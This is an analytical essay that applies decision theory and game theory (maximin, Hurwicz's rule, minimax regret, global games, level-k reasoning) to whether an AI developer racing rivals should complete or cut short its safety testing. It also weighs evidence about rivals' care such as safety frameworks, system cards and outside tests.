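The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that he can take only by catching a plane. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of going is death in a crash, so a person who follows maximin has to turn down Chicago however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a remote possibility settle a choice regardless of its probability, since someone who always did so could never cross a street.

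His New Yorker ends up too timid, while the AI developer ends up too willing to skip safety tests. Both make the same error of letting one bad possibility decide their choice, regardless of its probability.

Harsanyi's alternative is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, using a subjective probability if there is nothing better. The developer would then compare its best estimate of q with the belief threshold. An estimate of 60 per cent was too low to justify holding back when c was 3, but it is high enough when c is 6, because the expected payoff is then 2.8 for holding back and 1.2 for cutting corners.

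The best reply to Harsanyi is that the 60 per cent may be invented. He was reviewing a book by the philosopher John Rawls, who objected to probabilities with no basis in empirical evidence. A developer has no long record of similar races and may have little evidence about today's rivals. An analyst might write down 60 per cent when they could as easily have written 70, and they probably couldn't defend the difference. If the threshold is two-thirds, that choice determines the company's decision.

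Harsanyi answers that people can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose someone offers you a free choice between two bets, one paying $100 if a candidate wins an election and the other paying $100 if the candidate loses. It would be foolish to refuse both, and if you take the first, you are acting as if the candidate had at least an even chance. In the same way, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst case had a probability of one, or close to it. Harsanyi adds that anyone whose choices meet a few conditions of rationality must behave as if they had subjective probabilities. One condition is that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C.

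This is a good answer to maximin, because if 60 per cent is invented, so is zero. It is a weaker defence of exact figures, because the bet on the candidate reveals only that your probability is between a half and one. Similarly, a developer that holds back when c is 6 reveals only that it is acting as if q were at least one-third. More bets would narrow the range, but the same person might choose differently a week later. A developer can also be perfectly consistent and still be badly wrong about its rivals.

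Rawls had moral reasons for using maximin that a developer can't rely on. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more over moral ideals than over a technical point about decisions. Rawls wanted to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality among people choosing principles of justice for their society. Even if maximin suits that purpose, it doesn't follow that a company should use it to decide how long to test a model.

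### Equal probabilities and weighted optimism

A developer with no evidence about the probability could treat every possibility as equally likely, an idea that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the rival is either careful or careless, q is then one-half. When c is 3, holding back is worth 3.5 and cutting corners is worth 4. When c is 6, holding back is worth 2 and cutting corners is worth 1. The developer switches to holding back when c passes twice g, as it does under minimax regret, because the two rules always agree when there are two actions and two possibilities.

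Assigning equal probabilities is difficult because the result can depend on what counts as one possibility. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example with two possibilities, in which one option pays 8 in the first and 2 in the second, and another pays 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first option has the higher expected payoff, 5 to 4. If the second possibility is divided into two versions with the same payoffs, each of the three possibilities gets a probability of one-third, and the other option has the higher expected payoff, 5 to 4.

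A developer with three rivals could run into this problem. It might list two possibilities, that all three are careful or that at least one is not, which makes q one-half. It might instead count the careless rivals, from none to three, which makes q one-quarter. Or it might list all eight combinations of careful and careless rivals, which makes q one-eighth. With the payoffs for c = 6, the threshold is one-third, so the developer holds back if it uses the first list and cuts corners if it uses either of the others.

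Gustafsson thinks the objection proves too much, because it would rule out every plausible rule. Theorists often compare rules by the reasonable conditions each one satisfies, as Milnor (1951) did in *Games Against Nature*. Gustafsson shows that five such conditions can't all hold. Suppose option A pays 2 in one state of the world and 1 in another, while option B pays 1 and 2. If neither state seems more likely, A and B are equally good. If we divide the second state in two, A pays 2, 1, 1 and B pays 1, 2, 2. If dividing states makes no difference, A and B are still equally good. A third option, C, pays 2, 2, 1. These are the same payoffs as B's in a different order, so B and C are equally good, and so are A and C. But C should be better than A, because it pays more in one state and never pays less.

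No rule meets all the conditions, and Gustafsson would let the ranking depend on how people divide up the states. Under maximin, instead, an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better may not rank above it. Minimax regret has the same defect, and it also lets an added option change the ranking of the old ones.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that uses only the best and worst results of each action, so dividing a state into several doesn't change the choice. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the rule to a three-page note from February 1951, which dealt with cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. The decision-maker chooses a weight for the best result, gives the remaining weight to the worst, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. With a weight of 40 per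 cent on the best result and c at 6, holding back scores 1.2 and cutting corners scores 0.8.

In the running example, this weight works just like the probability that the rival is careful, because both actions do best against a careful rival. The developer holds back if the weight is above g/c, the belief threshold. Maximin is the special case in which the weight is zero. A complete optimist compares only the best results. Holding back has a best result of 6, while the other action's is 5 when c is 3 and 2 when c is 6, so the optimist holds back in both cases. Optimism therefore leads to more safety work here, although in many decisions it leads to more risk-taking.

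However, the weight expresses an attitude, and it isn't obvious how evidence could change it. Twenty rivals are much less likely to all be careful than a single rival is, but if the best and worst results stay the same, so does the developer's choice. Hurwicz proved that any rule meeting a few plausible conditions must ignore everything between the extremes. The 2020 essay on his criterion argues that this is too restrictive. It also shows that the conditions contradict one another if we add the principle that an option which is never worse and sometimes better should win. C violates this principle in Gustafsson's example.

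### A range of probabilities

Analysts who can't agree on a figure for q may still agree that it lies between 50 and 90 per cent. In 1989 the economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a foundation for a rule that uses such a range. The decision-maker works out the expected payoff of each action at every probability in the range and picks the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

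In the race, the expected payoff of both actions rises with q, so each is lowest at the bottom of the range. The developer should therefore hold back if the lowest value of q is above the threshold. With a range of 50 to 90 per cent, it cuts corners when c is 3, because 50 per cent is below the threshold of two-thirds, and holds back when c is 6.

This rule avoids the problem in Harsanyi's example. If the New Yorker thinks the chance of a crash is somewhere between zero and one in a million, the worst case is one in a million, and they can take the job in Chicago. The rule approaches the ordinary comparison of expected payoffs as evidence narrows the range, and it becomes maximin if the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

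It still has some of maximin's bias. An analyst who widens the range downwards to be safe gives the developer a reason to cut corners. The bias is smaller if the developer treats its uncertainty about the disaster in the same way, because assuming the worst about rivals while using a middling estimate of the danger applies caution only where it favours speed. Suppose q is between 40 and 60 per cent, and c is between 1 and 6. At the midpoints, 50 per cent and 3.5, cutting corners is slightly better, by 3.5 to 3.25. The worst combination for either action is a q of 40 per cent and a c of 6, where holding back is better, by 1.2 to 0.8.

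Minimax regret can also be applied to a range. The developer's regret from holding back is greatest at the lowest q, and its regret from cutting corners is greatest at the highest. If regret is measured in expected payoffs, comparing these two values shows that the developer should hold back when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. For a range of 50 to 90 per cent, the midpoint is 70 per cent, which is just above the two-thirds threshold when c is 3.

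| Rule, with d = 0 | Hold back if | c = 3 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Never | Cut corners | Cut corners |
| Single probability of 60% | q is above g/c | Cut corners | Hold back |
| Equal probabilities | c is above 2g | Cut corners | Hold back |
| Hurwicz, with 40% on the best result | The weight is above g/c | Cut corners | Hold back |
| Minimax regret | c is above 2g | Cut corners | Hold back |
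| Worst case over 50–90% | The lowest q is above g/c | Cut corners | Hold back |
| Minimax regret over 50–90% | The midpoint is above g/c | Hold back | Hold back |

### Averages and final outcomes

Every payoff in these comparisons is an average over who wins the race and whether a disaster happens. Some of the answers change if the developer applies the same rules to final outcomes instead, for example when a c of 3 stands for a 10 per cent chance of losing 30.

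In the example, winning is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If the developer holds back, its worst final outcome is that a careless rival wins and a disaster follows, for a payoff of 2 − 30 = −28. If it cuts corners, it might still lose the race and suffer the disaster, so its worst payoff is also −28. Maximin therefore no longer favours cutting corners and ranks the two actions equally, although the race hasn't changed. Hurwicz's rule ranks them equally too, whatever the weight, because their best outcome is also the same, a payoff of 10 for winning without a disaster.

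Under minimax regret, the developer holds back, whereas with averaged payoffs and the same c of 3 it cut corners. Its worst regret from cutting corners is 30, which comes when the rival is careful, the developer would have won anyway, and its haste causes the disaster. Its worst regret from holding back is 8, which comes from losing a race it would otherwise have won. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, holding back would be as unreasonable as refusing to fly to Chicago, but minimax regret would still require it.

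A developer can avoid both problems by averaging over the uncertainties to which it can assign reasonable probabilities, such as whether it would win with or without a particular test. It then needs a special rule only for the remaining uncertainties.

### Which rule fits which state of knowledge

Before choosing a rule, the developer should check whether the choice matters. Suppose its analysts would defend any q between 50 and 90 per cent. If the threshold is one-third, every value in that range leads the developer to hold back, and if the threshold is 95 per cent, every value leads it to cut corners. In either case, it doesn't need to settle the exact figure.

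When the evidence supports a fairly firm estimate of q, the developer should compare that estimate with the threshold. This rule makes the fullest use of what the developer knows, and the other rules have no compensating advantage in this case.

The choice is hard when the threshold falls inside the range. Using the lowest value protects the developer against being left behind by careless rivals. Using the midpoint, as minimax regret does, also accounts for the chance that the developer will cause a disaster nobody else would have caused. The midpoint is the better choice for decisions about safety work, because the developer may have left other people's losses out of c and the lowest value already favours speed.

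A developer that cannot defend any range for the probability should hold back if c is more than twice g. Minimax regret and equal probabilities both give this answer. The developer should consider only two cases, that all its rivals are careful or that not all of them are, and should settle the list of options before anyone calculates the results. Hurwicz's rule adds little here because the developer would have to choose the weight without evidence, but it can show how much optimism a plan requires. For example, holding back when c is 3 requires a weight of more than two-thirds on the best result, which the people approving the plan may want to know.

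Maximin suits a contest over market share with no shared disaster at stake. It is a poor reason to skip tests on a dangerous model, because a rival that would be hurt by the same disaster is not the kind of opponent von Neumann had in mind. Developers are also rarely completely ignorant about their rivals. In the running example, when c is 6, a rival that expected the developer to be careful would lose 4 by cutting corners. A developer that knows even roughly what its rivals stand to lose can rule out some values of q before using any of these rules.

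## Reasoning about a rival whose payoffs are unknown

A developer that can't observe what its rivals do may still know something about what they want. A rival that fears a disaster has a reason to hold back if it expects others to be careful, while one that thinks the danger is imaginary has no such reason. If the developer can estimate how likely each kind of rival is, it can work out limits for q instead of guessing.

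### Replacing one unknown rival with several known ones

A rival's conduct depends on its payoffs, on what it believes about the developer's payoffs, on what it thinks the developer believes about its own, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before the game that gives each player a type. The type fixes the player's payoffs and what it knows about the others. Each player learns only its own type, but everyone knows the lottery's odds. In one of his examples, two companies compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Each can work out what every type of competitor would do and weight the results by the odds.

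The simplest version for an AI race has two types of rival. A willing rival holds back if it is confident enough that the developer will too, and a committed rival cuts corners whatever it expects. Let t be the probability that the rival is willing. If every willing rival holds back, q equals t, so the developer should hold back if t is at least g/c. In the running example, where g is 2 and there is no added risk, this threshold is one-third when the disaster cost is 6 and two-thirds when it is 3.

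A willing rival makes the same calculation about the developer. Suppose c is 3 for both, and the developer is 90 per cent sure that its rival is willing, but the rival is only 50 per cent sure that the developer is. The rival will cut corners, because 50 per cent is below its threshold of two-thirds. If the developer knows about the rival's doubts, it should expect the rival to cut corners, even though it is almost certain that the rival is willing. People who know that their own company means well can easily overlook a rival's doubts about it.

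Even if both sides clear the threshold, a willing rival may still cut corners because it expects the developer to do so. With t at 80 per cent and c at 3, holding back has an expected payoff of 5.0, against 4.6 for cutting corners, if all willing rivals hold back. If only three-quarters of them do, q drops to 60 per cent and cutting corners is better. Whatever the value of t, it is an equilibrium for both sides to cut corners. So t sets an upper limit on q, but q could still be as low as zero.

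### How a little doubt spreads

If there are only two types of rival, a 10 per cent chance of facing a committed one does little to reduce restraint, because the remaining 90 per cent is above both thresholds. But real companies differ by degrees, and the same 10 per cent chance can then eliminate restraint.

Suppose the developer and its rival each come from the mixture in the table. Each knows its own disaster cost and the make-up of the mixture, but not the other's cost.

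| Share of developers | Own disaster cost | Confidence needed to hold back | Highest q if all groups above cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | None is enough | 100% |
| 20% | 2.1 | 95% | 90% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 80% | 70% |
| 20% | 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 30% | 6 | 33% | 30% |

The top group cuts corners whatever it expects its rival to do, so nobody can be more than 90 per cent confident that a rival will hold back. Developers with a cost of 2.1 need more confidence than that, so they cut corners too. This lowers the maximum confidence to 70 per cent, which is too low for the next group, and so on down the table. All of these developers end up cutting corners, even though nine in ten would hold back if they were sure their rival would do the same.

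The process needs an unbroken chain of intermediate cases. If the developers with a cost of 2.1 had a cost of 6 instead, the most nervous of the willing developers would need to be 80 per cent confident and could be 90 per cent confident, so the doubt would spread no further.

Baliga and Sjöström proved a general result of this kind in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, two countries decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that doesn't build loses L if the other does. A country that builds pays a cost k, which only it knows, and gains a small amount m if the other doesn't build. Each country's k is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Every possible k is below L, so a country prefers to build if it is sure the other will. A country whose k is also below m builds whatever the other does.

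The result depends on how common low costs are. If, for every k, the chance that the opponent's cost is k or less is at least k/L, then both countries build in the only equilibrium, however small m is. If this condition fails and m is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some countries refrain.

If L = 10, m = 0.1 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, the condition is met and only 1.25 per cent of countries are committed to building. A country that expects a 1.25 per cent chance of facing an armed opponent will build if its own cost is below about 0.22, which raises the share that build to 2.8 per cent. Repeating the step raises the share to 4.7 per cent, then 7.1, then 10, and by the fifteenth step every country builds.

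The condition fails if low costs are rare enough, or if each side already roughly knows the other's cost. An even distribution of costs represents very vague knowledge, which lets doubt spread. Baliga and Sjöström also show that doubt can't spread in this way if both sides know one country's cost. A developer could therefore protect restraint by making its own payoffs known, even if it learned nothing more about its rival. To do this, it would need some signal that a careless company would not copy.

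Doubt spreads only where one side's carelessness encourages the other's. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that, in its bargaining game, one side's toughness encourages the other's when losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage, and discourages it otherwise. In the AI race, the effect of a rival's carelessness depends on whether the disaster cost c is larger than the added risk d. If d is larger, fear of a careless rival is a reason to take more care.

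### What cheap talk can change

Rivals could tell each other what they intend. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. Cheap talk looks useless in the weapons game, because every country wants its opponent unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is still certain under the most obvious arrangement, in which the countries with low costs call themselves hawks and the rest call themselves doves.

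In a less obvious arrangement that works, countries with middling-to-low costs, which the paper calls "fairly tough", say "hawk". All others say "dove", including the "very tough" countries with the lowest costs. If both countries say "hawk", neither builds. If only one does, both build. If both say "dove", the very tough build and the rest do not.

Ordinary countries call themselves doves because they want to avoid an arms race, and calling themselves hawks would start one more often. Very tough countries pose as doves to keep their opponents unarmed. Fairly tough countries care most about matching what the opponent does, and they call themselves hawks because this lets them find out for certain what that will be. Separating them from the doves breaks the chain of intermediate cases through which doubt was spreading. When committed countries are rare enough, the chance of an arms race drops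 from certainty to nearly zero.

Both the most careful and the most reckless AI companies might promise to be careful. A developer can reasonably act on such a promise if the reckless kind is rare, but it will sometimes be deceived. Baliga and Sjöström show that no arrangement based on talk can prevent such deception unless it makes an arms race certain. One of their historical cases is the 1935 naval agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, which Hitler signed without intending to keep.

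The result shows that talk can help, but the same model also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, and another in which peace holds only about half the time. Two AI companies also seem unlikely to read a pair of aggressive statements as a sign that both will be careful, unless they had some earlier understanding. Talk achieves nothing if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because every rival is then committed.

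### Small private errors about the danger

In the weapons game, the two countries' costs are independent. AI developers may instead face a common danger and have slightly different estimates of it. This situation can be modelled as a global game, in which each player observes the true payoffs with a small private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) shows that such errors can remove one of the two equilibria of a stag hunt with two players and two actions.

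Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, illustrate the argument with two investors. Each gets θ if both invest, θ − 1 if it invests alone, and 0 if it stays out. If both know that θ is between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria. But if each sees θ with a small private error, a rational investor invests when its estimate is above one-half and stays out when it is below.

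The same reasoning applies to the running example. Suppose c is the same for both developers, and each estimates it with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1. A developer whose estimate is below 2 cuts corners whatever it expects its rival to do. A developer whose estimate is 2.1 thinks there is about a 24 per cent chance that its rival's estimate is below 2. It can therefore be at most 76 per cent confident that its rival will show restraint, and it needs to be 95 per cent confident, so it cuts corners too. Its rival can work this out, so the lowest estimate at which restraint could make sense rises from 2 to about 2.2, then to 2.3, then to 2.5, and so on until it is close to 4.

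It stops there because a developer at the dividing line thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. That makes q one-half, so holding back is worthwhile only if half of c is at least g, or c is at least 2g. More accurate estimates don't change this, because q is still one-half at the dividing line however small the errors are.

If both developers knew the disaster cost c exactly, and knew that they both knew it, mutual restraint would be possible whenever c is at least 2. If each developer instead estimates c with a small private error, mutual restraint is ruled out when c is between 2 and 4, which includes the example's value of 3.

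When c is above 4, mutual restraint and mutual carelessness both survive. In the investors' game, the reasoning can start from both ends of the range of θ, because an investor who is sure that θ is above 1 does better by investing, whatever the other does. In the running example, it can start from only one end of the range of c. A developer facing a careless rival loses g by holding back, however large c is, so holding back is not dominant at any level of danger. Even when c is 6, the argument shows only that restraint is possible.

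Added risk can provide the missing upper starting point for this reasoning. Suppose d is always one-third of c. If c is above 6, d is above 2, and holding back is better even against a careless rival. The reasoning can now work down from 6 as well as up from 2. The two lines of reasoning meet at 3, and above that restraint is the only choice left. This holds even when c is 4 or 5, where a developer that was certain its rival was careless would still cut corners. Evidence that a second careless developer adds to the danger therefore makes restraint more likely at moderate levels of danger too, provided that nobody can rule out the higher levels in advance.

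More rivals make things worse by raising the dividing line. With three rivals, a developer at the line has a one-in-four chance that all three have higher estimates than its own, so its q is one-quarter and, if g is still 2, the line rises from 4 to 8. These figures depend on a simple model with one kind of developer and two actions. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner) shows that with more players or actions, the outcome can depend on fine details of the errors.

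With one rival, the dividing line is 2g, the same as under the rule of equal probabilities. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the general solution for two players as roughly the best response to the belief that the other player's two actions are equally likely. The rule looked arbitrary when ignorance was the only reason for it, but here it gives the right choice between 2 and 4 even for a developer that could follow the whole chain of reasoning.

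All this depends on the errors being private. Baliga and Sjöström note that a sufficiently precise public signal can restore both equilibria. If the developers shared one trusted estimate of the danger, and each knew that the others relied on it, restraint would again be possible at a disaster cost of 3, though mutual carelessness would remain possible. A developer with good evidence of danger therefore has a selfish reason to publish it.

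### Why a leader may pause while a laggard races

A rival's payoffs also depend on its position. Roussel and colleagues describe the position of two states racing towards superintelligence with four quantities:

- the capability gap between the front-runner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing
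- the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, which makes a given lead less decisive

The earlier thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 are for equally capable states and assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. The paper's formulas also give thresholds for unequally capable states. The table shows how bad losing control must be before each state pauses, with the same winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty as in the earlier case.

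| Front-runner's chance of winning if both do the same | Front-runner pauses if the laggard pauses | Front-runner pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the front-runner pauses | Laggard pauses even if the front-runner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A larger lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. For example, in the bottom row with a cost of 2, when the laggard races, the front-runner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if it races too and a 62 per cent chance if it pauses. Its expected payoff is still higher from pausing (0.51) than from racing (0.45), because a win by racing may end in catastrophe. If both pause, the laggard has only a 12 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.12. If it races alone, its chance rises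 to 38 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.21, even after allowing for catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is for both sides to race, and in "Safe Harmony" it is for both to pause. In "Trust", the case described earlier, each of these outcomes is stable.

Trust is possible only when the race is fairly close. When the two states are equal, it is possible at costs from 1.6 to 8.9. When the front-runner has a 73 per cent chance of winning, that range narrows to between 2.8 and 4.3. Above about 79 per cent the range disappears, and each state can predict the other from the payoffs alone. A developer well ahead of its rivals therefore has less need to estimate their intentions than one in a close race, but it shouldn't expect them to share its reasons for pausing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised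 AI Race Experiment* reports a similar tendency among human players in a laboratory race.

A smaller advantage for the winner favours restraint. When that advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. A developer should therefore ask how much each rival would lose by coming second. A company whose investors expect it to dominate the market may behave very differently from a division of a large company that has other income.

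The 15 per cent is the least well-supported of the model's inputs. Roussel and colleagues cite survey results in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters on this scale, but those results are compatible with many other figures. The number also affects how much speed a racing state gains, because the model ties that speed to the safety the state gives up. At 5 per cent, racing is safer but gains less speed, and the thresholds for equal states become 2.9 and 5.2. A company that could gain a lot of speed for very little risk, or the reverse, wouldn't fit either set of numbers.

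In the model, both states also know the size of the gap and agree on the cost of losing control. If they disagree about the cost, each has to treat the other's estimate as part of the other's type. In the bottom row, a front-runner that puts the cost at 5 would expect the laggard to pause, but a laggard that puts it at 2 would race.

### How much reasoning to credit rivals with

The results so far assume that rivals reason well, but some of them assume much more than others.

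Equilibrium reasoning is the most demanding approach because it assumes that every player chooses its best response and has correct beliefs about what each type of rival will do. In the race with two types, leaving aside random choices, these assumptions imply that q is either t or zero. They don't determine which, and they don't explain how companies would form correct beliefs about a race that happens once.

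Rationalizability drops the assumption that players' beliefs are correct. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that are not a best response to anything the other players might still do. This requires only that players are rational, believe the others are rational, believe the others believe this, and so on. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, describe this as a standard benchmark in game theory and note that people in experiments depart from it.

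In the two-type race, both actions are rationalizable for a willing rival, provided it thinks the developer is likely enough to be willing. The developer can therefore conclude only that q lies between zero and t. If t is below g/c, the developer should cut corners, because even the highest possible q is too low to justify holding back. If t is above g/c, the developer needs a rule for choosing a probability within the range. Under minimax regret, the developer uses the midpoint, t/2. With t at 90 per cent, the midpoint is 45 per cent, so the developer would hold back when c is 6 and cut corners when c is 3.

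The spread of doubt doesn't depend on equilibrium reasoning either, because repeated removal is enough to produce it in both the weapons game and the global game. But it takes many steps, five for the mixture of five groups and fifteen for the weapons example. At the last step, a company has to be confident about many layers of what it and its rival believe about each other's beliefs.

Level-k models assume that people stop reasoning much sooner. Jin (2020) defines a level-0 player as one who follows some simple habit without thinking about anyone else. Each higher level gives the best response to the level below, so level 1 responds to level 0 and level 2 responds to level 1. The next table applies this to the mixture of five groups, assuming that the level-0 habit is to finish the safety work.

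| Level of the rival | Chance that it holds back | Developer with c = 3 | Developer with c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 2 | 70% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 3 | 50% | Cut corners | Hold back |
| 4 | 30% | Cut corners | Cut corners |
| 5 | 0% | Cut corners | Cut corners |

If all developers in this mixture reason all the way to equilibrium, they all cut corners. But a developer with a disaster cost of 6 should hold back if its rivals think only two or three steps ahead. Companies that reason less deeply can therefore show more restraint, because they stop before concluding that they should cut corners.

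But the answer depends heavily on what level-0 rivals do. If they choose at random, q is one-half, and only level-1 developers with a disaster cost above 4 hold back. In the mixture, these are the 30 per cent with a cost of 6. Even a developer with that cost should cut corners against a level-1 rival, because the rival has only a 30 per cent chance of holding back, just below the one-third the developer needs. If level-0 rivals cut corners, nobody at any level holds back. Before relying on a level-k model, a developer should therefore find out what its rivals do by default, such as whether they fully test before release unless someone intervenes.

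There is some evidence that people reason only to a limited depth. Kneeland (2016) shows that models of limited-depth reasoning explain the main experimental results in coordinated attack games, where an attack succeeds only if enough players join in. Equilibrium mispredicts how public and private information affect coordination in these games. This is a reason to doubt the precise line at 2g, which comes from a long chain of reasoning about private information.

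How many steps ahead a person thinks isn't a fixed trait, though. Alaoui and Penta tested a theory in which people weigh whether thinking further is worth the effort. They varied the payoffs and what players believed about their opponents, and the results strongly supported the theory. An AI company with billions at stake and months to plan may think more steps ahead than a student in a laboratory. The developer should check how many steps ahead a rival could think before the developer's own choice would need to change. In the table, a disaster cost of 3 supports restraint against rivals who think up to two steps ahead, and a disaster cost of 6 supports it against rivals who think up to three.

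## Estimating rivals' conduct from evidence

Working out a rival's payoffs often leaves a developer with a wide range for q. In the race with two types of rival, q could be anything from zero to t. Evidence of the rival's conduct can narrow this range, though much of it comes from the rival itself, which has reasons to look careful.

### Updating step by step

The developer should first decide what to predict, for example whether a rival will finish its planned safety tests before its next release. It then needs a base rate, the share of similar companies in similar positions that have done so. Next, it lists what it has observed about this rival and estimates how likely a careful rival would be to produce each item, and how likely a careless one would be. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. Using Bayes' rule, the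 developer then multiplies the odds that the rival is careful by this ratio.

Suppose the base rate is 0.40 (odds of 2 to 3), and a careful rival is twice as likely as a careless one to produce each of two independent pieces of evidence.

| | Odds that the rival is careful | Probability | c = 6 (threshold 1/3) | c = 3 (threshold 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2 to 3 | 0.40 | Hold back | Cut corners |
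| After one item | 4 to 3 | 0.57 | Hold back | Cut corners |
| After two items | 8 to 3 | 0.73 | Hold back | Hold back |

When the disaster cost is 6, the developer would have held back anyway, so only evidence that the rival is careless could change its choice. A single item that is one and a half times as likely to come from a careless rival as from a careful one would lower the probability that the rival is careful from 0.40 to 0.31, just under the threshold. When the cost is 3, the developer needs evidence of care with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 3, and one item of this strength isn't enough. A developer can use this calculation to see which findings would change its choice before it spends money on intelligence about rivals.

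The second item counts in full only if, once the first is known, a careful rival would still be twice as likely as a careless one to produce it. News coverage often fails this test. For instance, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the findings of a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A developer that has already used the scorecard learns nothing more about rivals from the article. Other items overlap in part. If, among companies that produce the first item, 90 per cent of the careful ones and 75 per cent of the careless ones also produce the second, the second item has a ratio of only 1.2. The probability is then 0.62 instead of 0.73, and the developer with a disaster cost of 3 still cuts corners.

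The base rate is the hardest number to defend, because nobody has a record of which companies finished their safety work and the rate depends on which companies count as similar. With a base rate of 0.30, the same two items lead to 0.63, and with 0.50 they lead to 0.80. A developer that can't choose between these base rates should calculate with both and treat the results as a range. Under the midpoint rule, this range is enough for it to hold back at a disaster cost of 3.

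### What each kind of evidence is worth

Public statements are the weakest evidence because they are so easy to make. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for safety practice, after finding that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation warranted. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if many companies in several countries stopped at once on terms that everyone could verify. A rival in a stag hunt who was willing to stop if the others did would say this, but so could one committed to continuing regardless, since the condition may never be met.

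A company's admission against its interest deserves more weight. When Anthropic announced that its misuse classifiers fell short of its standard, it gave customers and regulators grounds to complain, and a careless company would more likely have kept quiet.

Some companies publish safety frameworks that set out how they will test for and limit serious risks. A framework takes more effort than a statement, but frameworks are now common. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic since it published the first framework in September 2023. Having a framework therefore does little to distinguish a leading company from its rivals, and lacking one is more informative.

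Developers can also change their safety frameworks when those frameworks start to constrain them. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or withdrawn similar pledges. Close readers of Anthropic's old policy might have expected this, because a footnote already allowed the company to lower its protections if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. However, such changes aren't always evidence of carelessness.

 

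Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a promise it won't follow. A company that takes its promises seriously may withdraw one it can't keep, while a careless company may ignore the promise without withdrawing it.

System cards and risk reports contain results. A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, also assess the overall risk and explain why the company went ahead. These reports give a competitor more to check, but Anthropic still decides what to redact, and outside review is compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on extremely capable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm the developers' results.

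The law now requires some of these disclosures. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and a report on each new frontier model, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks for similar documents from companies that sign it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both. In it, OpenAI commits to publishing material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and to considering every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. It says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

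A legal duty discourages lying, but perhaps only slightly. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the embarrassment of being caught probably matters more. Competitors also never see some of the most useful material. Developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to California's emergency services office, and their full European model reports to the EU's AI Office.

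A company doesn't control the results of outside tests, but a competitor still has to check what the tests measured. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by British and American government institutes of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. Moonshot could have deliberately limited the model's hacking skills, or it could have not yet managed to build them. The score is therefore better evidence of how close Moonshot is to its American rivals than of how careful it is. Evidence of care would have to come from testers who saw the model before release and could report whether the company fixed the problems they found.

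The ratios in the next table are rough judgements, which a developer should replace with its own.

| Evidence that a rival is careful | Illustrative ratio | A base rate of 0.40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | 1.1 | 0.42 |
| Published safety framework | 1.2 | 0.44 |
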